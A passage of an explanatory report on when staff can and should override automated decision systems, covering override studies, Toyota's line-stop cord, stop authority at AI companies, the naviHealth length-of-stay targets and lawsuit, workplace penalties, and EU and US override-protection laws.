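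Advisers can be useful without a veto, because a regulator may take good advice. Outside experts with no responsibility for running an exam system arguably shouldn't control it. But an organisation may mistake such a group for a safeguard when nobody has to act on what it finds. An advisory group could at least have the right to publish its objections, or to require a written answer from someone who can stop the process.

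Authority to override doesn't help much either if people don't know how to use it. Since 2010, judges in Spain's Basque Country have had access to a score that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They were free to disregard it, but judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the score and were unsure how to weigh it. In some cases they followed it without question.

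A reviewer in that position needs to know what the system is for and what should make her override it. In the benefits office, the rule might be to cancel a debt when a payslip contradicts the estimated earnings, and to hold it when the file contains no evidence of when the claimant earned the money. The rule can't cover every case, so she also needs permission to act on something it leaves out.

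### Why employers restrict overrides

In several careful studies, people who overrode a system made its results worse, which gives employers a better argument for restricting overrides than the need to keep work moving.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. After the firms introduced it, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Managers could still make exceptions by hiring a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. The managers who made the most exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner, which suggests that they were not generally acting on something the test had missed.

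Bail judges have more training than most hiring managers, and their decisions have higher stakes. Their overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this by comparing judges who were assigned similar cases more or less at random. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made overrides no better than random.

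In a third study, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car parts retailer whose merchants could change its software's recommendations. Overall, the merchants' changes reduced profit.

People may not make a system fairer either. The EDPS describes experiments in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave 1,400 professionals AI recommendations on hiring and lending. One AI system was designed to reduce bias and the other was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

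An employer who reads these studies could reasonably conclude that staff should have little freedom to override a system that works well. Limiting overrides would also protect claimants, because two people with the same facts would get the same answer whoever reviewed their cases. Anyone who wants reviewers to have more freedom has to explain why their overrides would be better than those of the managers, judges and merchants.

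### What an average can hide

The studies of managers, judges and merchants measure how well people did across many ordinary decisions. An employer also has to think about rare, severe errors, which may hardly affect an average. Suppose reviewers override 100 outputs. They make the result worse in 80 cases, which costs $100 each time. They improve it in 19, which saves $100 each time, and prevent a $20,000 loss in the remaining case.

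−(80 × $100) + (19 × $100) + $20,000 = +$13,900

Four out of five of these overrides were mistakes, yet the employer gained from allowing them. The result depends on how often a severe error comes up. If reviewers prevented only one such loss in 500 overrides, with everything else in proportion, the employer would lose $10,100. With these figures, the employer would break even at about one in 330. A trial with 100 overrides would often include no severe error, which would make a ban on overrides look better than it was.

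This argument could excuse almost any bad reviewer, since someone can always imagine a disaster she might prevent. An employer should ask for evidence that reviewers catch severe errors, for example by including serious faults among the seeded errors. Preventing severe errors also matters less in some work. A shop that orders too many brake pads loses some money, but an office that wrongly stops a family's only income may not be able to repair the damage.

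The averages also hide large differences between people and between tasks. In the bail study, the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to striking recent events. In the retail study, the merchants' changes reduced profit on established products but raised it on newer ones, which had less sales history for the software to learn from.

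Green noted that call screeners in child welfare also did comparatively well. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that such results are more likely where staff have training and experience in deciding without an automated system. That fits the bail and retail findings, since in all three cases the people who did well had some knowledge that the system lacked, but it doesn't prove that experience was the cause.

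An employer that wants to give only good overriders the power to override will have trouble identifying them. Suppose 10 of 100 reviewers get 60% of their overrides right and the other 90 get 40% right. If the employer gave full authority to anyone who was right in at least 12 of their last 20 overrides, about six of the good reviewers would pass, but so would about five of the other 90, by luck. If the employer waited for 100 overrides and required at least 50 to be right, nearly all the good reviewers would pass, along with two or three of the others. But a reviewer who overrode 0.58% of cases, as the Polish advisers did, would have to handle about 17,000 cases to reach 100 overrides.

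Poor overrides may also be partly the employer's fault. People can't easily improve if they never learn how their earlier decisions turned out. And if only the most stubborn staff are willing to fill in the form, the employer can't learn much from their overrides about what their colleagues would do with better information and an easier process. An employer should therefore test an improved process before banning overrides on the evidence of a bad one, although more freedom might not produce better decisions.

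In all three studies that support the employer, people replaced the system's answer with their own. A reviewer can also stop a decision and ask someone to look again, without claiming to know the right answer. If she is wrong, the usual result is a delay. An employer could let every reviewer put a case on hold but reserve the power to change the decision for those who have shown that they use it well. The benefits office could do this with the "Hold" button on its better screen. If reviewers held 3% of 6,000 cases a day, a second team would have 180 to examine, which would take 30 hours at ten minutes each.

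### Toyota's line-stop cord

Toyota designed its assembly lines to allow this kind of stop. A worker who noticed a problem could pull a cord that ran above the line. The worker didn't need to know the cause, propose a remedy or ask a manager first.

Pulling the cord normally set off a light and a sound, and a team leader came to help while the car kept moving through the worker's section. If they fixed the problem before the car reached the end of the section, the leader cancelled the call and the line never stopped. Otherwise, that part of the line stopped at a point where the other workers had finished their current tasks. The leader then decided when to restart it, and called in more senior staff if the problem was beyond the team. Afterwards, the team looked for the cause to keep the fault from returning.

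Under this arrangement, a mistaken pull might take up a minute of the leader's time and have no other effect on the factory. One person could raise the alarm and another could judge how serious the problem was, so the worker's judgement didn't need to be especially good. The Polish advisers were in nearly the opposite position. They had to reach their own conclusion and defend it in writing, and they couldn't expect anyone to come and help.

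Toyota needed many team leaders to make this work. Each typically looked after only about five workers, because the line would have stood idle if a leader took ten minutes to arrive. A benefits office that copied the cord but kept one supervisor for 40 reviewers would soon have a queue of reviewers waiting for help.

A factory in Fremont, California, offers some evidence that the employer's attitude matters more than the type of worker. General Motors, which had not allowed workers there to stop the line, closed the plant in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. Two years later the plant reopened as a joint venture with Toyota, which rehired many of the same workers and gave them a cord to stop the line. John Shook, who helped Toyota train them, writes in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that quality quickly became the best of any General Motors plant.

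The cord probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Toyota also changed the training, the organisation of teams and the way managers treated staff, and it promised to avoid layoffs where it could. But it is hard to attribute the improvement to better employees, since so many of them were the same people.

Not every workplace can copy a car factory. An unfair benefits decision is harder to recognise than a loose bolt, and delay harms someone whose rent depends on a payment, while a car can wait 20 minutes without harm. In such cases the office might pay the undisputed part while a second person reviews the rest.

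### Who can stop work at an AI company

AI companies have written rules on when to hold back a model, but those rules mainly concern the company's decisions, not its employees' powers. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews tests of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and can act without the group. In September 2024 OpenAI also announced that a committee of its board could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

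The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise tied decisions to tests of whether a model had crossed a threshold, such as the ability to give serious help with biological weapons. The chief executive and a designated officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough to proceed. Employees could report suspected breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

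Neither document gave an ordinary employee the authority to halt a training run or a release. Companies have sound reasons to leave the largest decisions to senior managers. A cancelled release affects customers, investors and perhaps the company's survival, and an engineer who sees one worrying result may not know what other tests have found. Senior managers can also be held to account for the choice in a way a junior employee can't.

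However, the people at the top often have the strongest reasons to continue and are rarely the first to notice a problem. An engineer who sees a model behaving unexpectedly at three in the morning may be able to shut it down with a single command. If she has to find an executive to approve it first, she is in much the same position as an adviser whose manager has to approve each change. A company can therefore be willing to shut a model down and still have nobody on duty who is allowed to do it.

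After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI announced a plan to pause some activity over unresolved security alerts. Like Toyota's cord, the plan doesn't require anyone to prove that harm will follow. Much depends on whether the person handling the alert can order the pause herself.

A short pause in training can be cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. Companies save copies of a model as training goes on, so they can usually resume from a recent one. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day, so that an hour's halt wastes about $42,000, and that a real fault would cost $10 million if it went unchecked. By the rule for worthwhile halts given earlier, the engineer should stop the run if the chance of a real fault is above

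42,000 ÷ (42,000 + 10,000,000) ≈ 0.4%

That is about one chance in 240, so a halt can be worthwhile even when the alarm is almost certainly false.

The company can't give this power to everybody. If 1,000 employees each stopped a run by mistake once a year, there would be nearly three halts a day, and if each lasted an hour, the run would be idle about 11% of the time. It makes more sense to give the authority to the few people on duty for that run. They could halt it for an hour or two on their own judgement, and someone more senior would have to decide whether to extend the pause. The person who decides on the restart need not be the one who stopped the work, as at Toyota, but should not be the person responsible for meeting the launch date.

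Stopping a model that customers already use is more disruptive, because a hospital or a bank may have built its own services on it. The person on duty might instead be allowed to switch off one risky function, such as the model's internet access, or to move customers back to the previous version. If the company hasn't prepared those options, she will probably do nothing.

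## What happens when staff are punished for slowing the process

A reviewer can have full authority to overrule a machine's decision and still be penalized for using it. Her manager may mark her down for finishing fewer cases than colleagues who approve everything, or blame her if the machine turns out to have been right. The policy that gives her the override usually mentions neither possibility.

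### The reviewer's choice

Her choice depends on how sure she is and on what each mistake would cost her. Let q be the chance, in her own estimate, that the output is wrong. Let F be the personal cost of following a wrong output, W the cost of overriding a right one, and D the cost her employer charges her for the delay, whoever was right. If she considers only her own interests, she overrides when

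qF > (1 − q)W + D, or equivalently q > (W + D) ÷ (F + W)

Suppose one office deducts 10 points from a reviewer's appraisal for following a wrong output, 20 for overriding a right one and 2 for any delay. Overriding causes a delay, so it is the better choice for her appraisal only if she is more than 73% sure that the output is wrong (22 ÷ 30). In a second office, which deducts 10 points for either mistake and none for delay, she has to be more than 50% sure.

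If she is 60% sure that a debt is wrong, she would lose 6 points on average by approving it in either office. By overriding it, she would lose an average of 10 points in the first office (0.4 × 20 + 2) and 4 in the second. She therefore approves the debt in the first office and overrides it in the second, although the file, her training and her opinion of the case are the same.

If D is as large as F, the threshold reaches 100%, and her best option is to approve the output even when she is certain it is wrong. This can happen in an office that punishes bad approvals severely but rarely finds them. If only one bad approval in 50 is found, a 100-point penalty becomes an expected penalty of 2 points, whereas her manager can see a delay the same afternoon.

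Most reviewers also care about the people in the files. If the reviewer in the first office counts a wrong debt as a further 20 points of harm to herself, F rises to 30 and her threshold falls to 44%. She will then override the debt and accept the likely damage to her appraisal. An office with such penalties depends on its staff being willing to accept that damage repeatedly.

### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

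Former employees of naviHealth, an American company that manages care after a hospital stay, say they faced that choice. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought the company in 2020. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and estimates how many days they will need in a nursing home. Case managers run the program, gather the medical records and recommend paying for more days or ending payment. A company doctor makes the final decision.

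Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents on how the company assessed case managers. In 2022 it expected them to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimates, and in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay 101 days in total. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his eighties for whom the program predicted 17 days. If it had predicted 17 days for each of them, the target would have allowed the whole group less than five extra days in total. A single patient who needed another week would have put the group over the target, unless others left early.

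Three former case managers told the reporters that they could be disciplined or even fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One said the program had become "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". A training document suggested how to answer nursing home staff who thought a patient was not safe to leave. The program's estimate already allowed for how ill the patient was, so the case manager could ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

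Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one of the three to give her name, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so it is unclear whether the company would have fired her for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

UnitedHealth said that naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said that doctors made adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that it judged employees on many factors. A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked into why when someone missed it.

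The target is well documented, and the company doesn't deny that supervisors followed up on it. The evidence that they punished people for missing it comes mainly from three former employees, two of them anonymous. The defence that doctors made the final decision is weaker than it seems, because a doctor is less likely to extend a stay if the case manager never asks. Lynch and the others said most of their requests for more days failed, which gave them another reason not to ask.

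Lynch said a supervisor told her she had too many appeals and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. She took this to mean she should have explained the decision to them better. Appeals also typically added several days to a stay, which counted against her target even if the patient was right. Appeals might otherwise have made case managers more careful about ending payment too early.

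Most refusals never reach that stage. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that in 2023 patients appealed only about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 88% may be much lower. But when a refusal isn't appealed, an error in it is unlikely to count against the person who recommended it.

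### What the lawsuit has settled so far

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, and no court has yet decided whether their account is true. The judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. These concern whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, saying the lawsuit "has no merit".

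The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations on this kind of care. The records go back to November 2017, well before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. The court refused to require the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee because the families had not shown that those records were relevant.

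Those records could settle much of what the interviews leave open, including how many case managers the company disciplined after their patients stayed too long, and whether that number rose as the target tightened. The public may have to wait for an answer. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to proceed as a class action, and gives an expected trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

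### Targets for speed and for using AI

An employer can discourage overrides without a target as specific as naviHealth's. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from annual tax totals, put a whole department under pressure to work fast. The department had been checking about 20,000 such cases a year, and by late 2016 was starting up to 20,000 a week. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes how the government had counted on savings of more than A$1 billion before the scheme began. The department could save that much only by processing a huge number of cases, so the budget had the effect of a throughput target.

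Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, told the Royal Commission that staff had instructions to leave obvious mistakes alone. She wrote to the head of the department about her concerns in early 2017, but the scheme continued. Her evidence doesn't by itself show that the department punished anyone for cancelling a debt.

In other workplaces, software can record each person's pace and use it to penalise them. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 6,047 firms by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The survey asked managers how they used software to direct and assess staff.

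| Use of software | US firms | Firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Leaderboards that other staff can see | about 50% | 7% |

These figures suggest that many American employers could easily penalize a reviewer for delay, perhaps without meaning to. A leaderboard can put pressure on her even if no manager mentions it, because everyone can see that she has finished fewer cases. The figures don't show how many workers lost out because they stopped to question a machine.

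More recently, companies have begun to assess staff on whether they use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told employees that performance reviews would include questions about their AI use. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Meta would assess employees on their "AI-driven impact" from 2026. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and would consider this in promotions. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in 2025 that he had fired engineers who missed his deadline to start using AI coding tools without a good reason.

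In all these cases the employer wanted people to use a tool, which is different from accepting what it produces. A programmer can work with a coding agent all day and throw away half of what it writes. Whether this discourages overrides depends on what the employer counts. Counting logins doesn't penalize a careful reviewer, but if the employer counts accepted suggestions, each rejection lowers her score.

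Output targets can also make colleagues pressure each other. At the software company described earlier, the chief technology officer wanted AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer. A reviewer there who sends a change back lowers a colleague's figures, and she may hesitate to do that to someone who will review her own work next week.

### Penalties that people expect

A reviewer acts on the consequences she expects, which may be milder or harsher than the real ones. The EDPS suggests that operators may not override an output because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. In the model, W stands for those consequences. The EDPS gives no figures for how common this fear is.

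Research on silence at work helps explain why staff fear being punished for slowing a process, though most of it is older than current AI systems. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people in professional and managerial jobs, and 85% could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. Some feared punishment, while others expected to be labelled troublemakers, damage a relationship or achieve nothing. A law against retaliation might help those who fear punishment, but it would do little for those who think nobody will listen.

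People can also learn to stay silent without being punished. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) describes rules that employees take for granted, such as never embarrassing the boss in public and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. A reviewer who follows the second rule will keep a 60% suspicion to herself in either of the two offices, since she can't yet prove it.

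An employer may remove a penalty and see no change in behaviour, because staff have no way to tell that it has gone. They might learn more from seeing a colleague hold a case, turn out to be wrong and suffer no harm than from reading a new policy.

Staff may also put their employer's interests first because they see that as their job, rather than out of fear. This may be why professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study of hiring and lending, described earlier, tended to put their company before fairness. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that these professionals saw it as their role to represent their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

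This finding comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, while the experiment had 1,411 participants. It shows how some professionals think about their job, but 13 people are too few to establish how common the attitude is. Nobody had threatened the volunteers. If many reviewers think as they do, protection from penalty won't produce many overrides that cost the company money, unless the company also tells its staff it wants such overrides. The volunteers asked for better guidance on when to override.

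### An experiment without a penalty for overriding

The experiment shows what people may do when they can override freely. First, 528 members of the public played job applicants, who did sums against the clock, or loan applicants, who decided how much of a loan to pay back. The 1,411 professionals, who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany, then each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some chose alone. Others saw grades from an AI and were told whether it used gender and nationality or ignored them.

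Each professional's pay depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. Choosing the weaker applicant therefore reduced their pay by the same amount whether they had followed the AI or overridden it, and they were not charged for delay. Under the model, people in this position should override the AI whenever they are more than 50% sure that it is wrong, as in the second office.

People who had the AI's advice overrode it very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and on average those with its advice earned no more than those who chose alone.

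The Polish advisers changed far fewer results, but we can't attribute the difference to penalties because the two groups' work and stakes were so different. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people always defer to a machine.

### Blamed for following, punished for overriding

A reviewer may be penalized whether they follow an AI system or override it. In August 2026 Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* described a California bill that would protect health workers who override an AI system. Liz Ortega, the legislator who wrote the bill, said nurses and other staff had told her their bosses expected them to follow the system's output. She described a "double bind" in which staff were blamed if they followed the output and it was wrong, but risked retaliation if they overrode it. This is a politician's account of what workers told her, so it is evidence that some of them fear penalties,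 but it doesn't show how many were penalized.

The model shows why an employer can't solve this by punishing bad approvals more severely. Suppose the first office raises F from 10 points to 20 and leaves W at 20 and D at 2. The threshold falls from 73% to 55%, so a reviewer who is 60% sure now overrides. But she still expects to lose 10 points, compared with 4 in the second office. Whether she overrides depends on the relative size of the penalties, but larger penalties also give her more reason to avoid the choice altogether. She may pass difficult cases to someone else, change what she enters so that the machine gives another answer, or leave her job.

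Doctors face a similar bind if a patient sues. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a short account of a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose. The patient was harmed in every version. People judged the doctor less harshly for accepting advice to give the standard treatment than for rejecting it. But when the AI recommended an unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard one.

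*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested how people assign blame for a missed diagnosis. Participants acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, about 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

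As a rough illustration, suppose these shares are the penalties in the model: 50 for following a wrong output, 73 for overriding a right one and none for delay. The threshold is then 73 ÷ 123, or about 59%. A radiologist who thought only of the lawsuit would have to be about 59% sure that a mark from the AI was a false alarm before telling the patient so.

The calculation covers only one direction of disagreement. A radiologist who reports something the AI missed will usually cause an extra test at worst, and patients rarely sue over that. Fear of blame may therefore make doctors reluctant to dismiss an alarm but willing to raise one, which could mean fewer missed cancers and more needless tests. The percentages also may not carry over to a courtroom, because participants in both studies read a brief summary by themselves, whereas a real jury hears experts and argues about the verdict. Participants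 in the radiology study were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, which a defence lawyer would probably tell a real jury.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes how a human operator can be blamed for a failure despite having had little control over what the system did. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which much of the early criticism targeted operators whose control room had given them confusing information.

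The Uber crash in Tempe had a similar result in court. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminally charging the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, but she had no say in how Uber staffed its cars or checked on its operators.

People stretch Elish's idea too far if they use it to excuse every operator. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, an operator who had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the harm can fairly take some of the blame. Elish's term fits best when the operator lacked at least one of these and investigators still look no further than her.

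Staff can also face anger over an organisation's decisions before anyone investigates. Lynch said patients accused her of cutting off their funding and some relatives screamed at her. She told them she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the decision. If her account is right, she was blamed by families for following the program's estimate and by her supervisors for not following it.

### How strong the causal evidence is

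The strongest evidence that penalties suppress overrides would come from giving similar reviewers the same cases under different penalties. None of the studies described so far did this. In the performance-pressure experiment mentioned earlier, some people could lose money, but not specifically for overriding.

The closest test comes from American bail courts. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Alex Albright studied Kentucky judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others, and separated the recommendation's effect from that of the risk score. When the recommendation was lenient, judges gave lenient bail terms noticeably more often in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could point out that the algorithm had advised release. In the model, this protection would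 lower F and so raise the threshold for overriding.

This is fairly good evidence that recommendations influence decisions beyond the information they contain. The explanation that judges fear criticism is less certain, because nobody can observe that fear directly. An elected judge's worries about reputation may also be a poor guide to a clerk's fear of losing her job.

The evidence from workplaces is even weaker. The Minnesota court cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The program, the company's ownership and its management all changed within a few years, so the rise can't be attributed to penalties for staff. In Poland, fear of supervisors was one of several obstacles that could have kept overrides rare.

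It is still reasonable to expect penalties to discourage overrides, since penalties change what people do, which is why employers use them. But nobody knows how many overrides a given penalty prevents, or how many of those would have been correct. A large office could find out at little expense with a three-month trial. It could stop counting delay in the appraisals of half its teams, chosen at random, and plant the same errors in every team's cases. If the teams under the new rule caught more of them, the difference would be an estimate of how many more errors staff miss under the old rule.

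### Consequences for careless overrides

Hospitals object that protecting people who override could also protect people who do it badly. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that his organisation reads the bill as leaving a clinician whose override harmed a patient "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care. She planned to amend the bill to make clear that employers could discipline staff for other reasons and that existing laws and procedures would still apply.

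Simon's concern is right about incentives in general. If W and D are both zero, the threshold is zero, and a reviewer who thinks only of herself should override whenever she has the slightest doubt. In a hospital, that could mean ignoring a correct warning of sepsis. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also suggests that people who override freely may do no better than people without advice.

A sensible employer would still penalize careless overrides, in proportion to the harm they do. Suppose that wrongly holding up a correct decision costs $50 in staff time, while letting a wrong refusal through costs a family $450. If the reviewer's penalties for these mistakes have the same ratio, with W at 1 and F at 9, and she faces no penalty for delay, she will override when she is more than 10% sure that the refusal is wrong. Equal penalties would be too harsh on overrides here, because she would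 let through refusals that she thought 40% likely to be wrong. For a sepsis alert, a wrong override should carry the larger penalty, since ignoring a real alert can kill a patient and checking a false one usually wastes a few minutes.

The employer also has to decide what counts as careless. A reviewer who overrides whenever she is 60% sure will be wrong in four of every ten such cases, even if she judges every file well. If the office punishes her each time the machine turns out to be right, it is punishing her for bad luck and will teach her to override only when she is nearly certain. It would be fairer to ask what she checked and whether her reasons were sound at the time. The same questions should apply to approvals, because approving a debt without opening the payslip is as careless as cancelling one without opening it.

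Only a long record can distinguish poor judgement from bad luck. If a reviewer is 60% sure each time she overrides but is right in only 35 of 100 overrides, she may need training, or a rule that lets her hold cases but not change them, before anyone considers discipline.

A penalty for delay is harder to defend than one for carelessness, because it falls equally on good and bad overrides. Employers still have a legitimate interest in how long the work takes. In the benefits office with 36 seconds per case, a ten-minute override takes as long as about 17 ordinary cases. If the office credits it as one case, the reviewer falls 16 cases behind each time she stops a wrong debt. Crediting it as 17 would remove the penalty, but it would also let a reviewer who had fallen behind catch up by rejecting cases she hadn't read. The office could instead exclude the time spent on overrides from her target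 and have a colleague check a sample of those overrides.

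## Legal protection for people who override

An employer that stops penalising overrides can start again, so reviewers need a law that gives them a claim if they lose their job over one. The EU has such a law for companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms, where software can hand out jobs, set pay and suspend a courier's account. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee the software's decisions. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override the software. They also get "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they carry out their functions.

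### Who can use Article 10

These few lines deal with all four conditions for a real override, if enough staff also means enough time. But they protect only the people a platform company appoints to oversee and evaluate its systems. A courier who refuses a dangerous route can't rely on them, and neither can a nurse or a benefits clerk. It is also unclear who within the company is protected. Article 11 requires each platform to name a contact person who can explain a suspension to the affected courier. That person must also have competence, training and authority, but Article 11 doesn't mention protection from dismissal.

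Article 10 doesn't require an overseer to show that she acted in good faith or had reasonable grounds, so read literally, it might protect careless overrides too. EU law gives similar protection to data protection officers, who check how an organisation handles personal data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that national protection for these officers must not prevent an employer from dismissing one who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job. A court might well read Article 10 the same way.

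The overseer may have more trouble than a courier in proving why she lost her job. Under Article 23, a courier who says the company dismissed him for using his rights only has to establish facts that suggest this. The company must then prove it had another reason. This rule covers "persons performing platform work", meaning people whose work the platform organises for its customers. An overseer in the company's office doesn't obviously belong to that group, so she may have to prove the company's motive under ordinary employment law. A court can still order the company to hand over relevant evidence.

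Data protection authorities can fine a company for breaches of Article 10 that concern data protection, up to the EU General Data Protection Regulation's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine doesn't give the overseer her job back, and her own claims depend on national law, because a worker generally can't sue a private employer under a directive itself. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and they could use them to give overseers the same help with proof that couriers get.

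### Three American bills

American legislators have focused on health care. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* on 9 October 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its health committee. On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575, Liz Ortega's bill for health workers, and signed AB 1979, Mia Bonta's bill on clinical judgement.

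| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575, final text | AB 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Health professionals, including those who decide coverage for insurers | Workers who provide direct patient care | Licensed health care providers |
| Freedom to override | When the professional judges it appropriate for the patient or necessary to obey the law | When the worker uses professional judgement within her scope of practice | Employer must take "reasonable steps" to preserve independent judgement |
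| Forbidden ground for punishment | "Because" of an override | "Based solely on" an override, or on following the system | None stated |
| Data on who overrides | No sharing of data that identify a clinician | No rule | No rule |
| What a punished worker can do | Complain to the US Labor Department or sue | Complain to the state's Labor Commissioner | Nothing new |
| Status | Introduced | Vetoed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

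The federal bill is the most detailed. A hospital or insurer that used AI to support clinical decisions would need a written policy that let professionals override it "in a timely manner". It would have to teach them how to override the system and what its limits are. A committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers would have to meet every quarter to review how the policy was working.

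The policy would have to forbid sharing "override data" about an identifiable clinician, meaning any data on whether she followed or departed from the system's outputs. naviHealth's length-of-stay target, described earlier, depended on such data. The bill would cover the company's case managers if they were licensed professionals or made coverage decisions. However, it doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a supervisor could still look at her own team's figures.

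This rule would protect clinicians from league tables, but it would also make it harder to find those who override carelessly. A hospital could still review the AI's performance and publish override rates for groups large enough to hide individuals. It would have more trouble discovering that one doctor dismisses every alert. The bill allows disclosure in court cases, including malpractice suits, but by then a patient may have suffered harm.

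The bill defines punishment broadly, to include dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor appraisal, a missed promotion and any other act or omission that leaves the professional materially worse off. If she complains to the Labor Department, she has to show that her override was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the override. Congress wrote this test for airline workers who report safety problems. In a 2024 case about a bank employee whose claim used the same test, the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower doesn't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

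A professional who went to court instead could recover her losses, or up to three times that amount, plus a fixed sum of $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation. A judge could put her back in her job while the case went on. The employer could not enforce a contract requiring private arbitration of such disputes.

The fixed sum might not deter a large hospital by itself. If one in ten punished clinicians sued, half of those won and each winner received $20,000, the hospital would pay an average of $1,000 per punishment. Back pay and legal fees would add to this, and the Labor Department could impose penalties of up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times as much for a repeat. If losing her job would cost a clinician $60,000 and she has an even chance of recovering it in court, she still stands to lose $30,000 on average, and she may have to manage without the money for years.

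The bill would protect a clinician from her employer, but patients could still sue her for malpractice or negligence if an override hurt them.

### How AB 2575 changed

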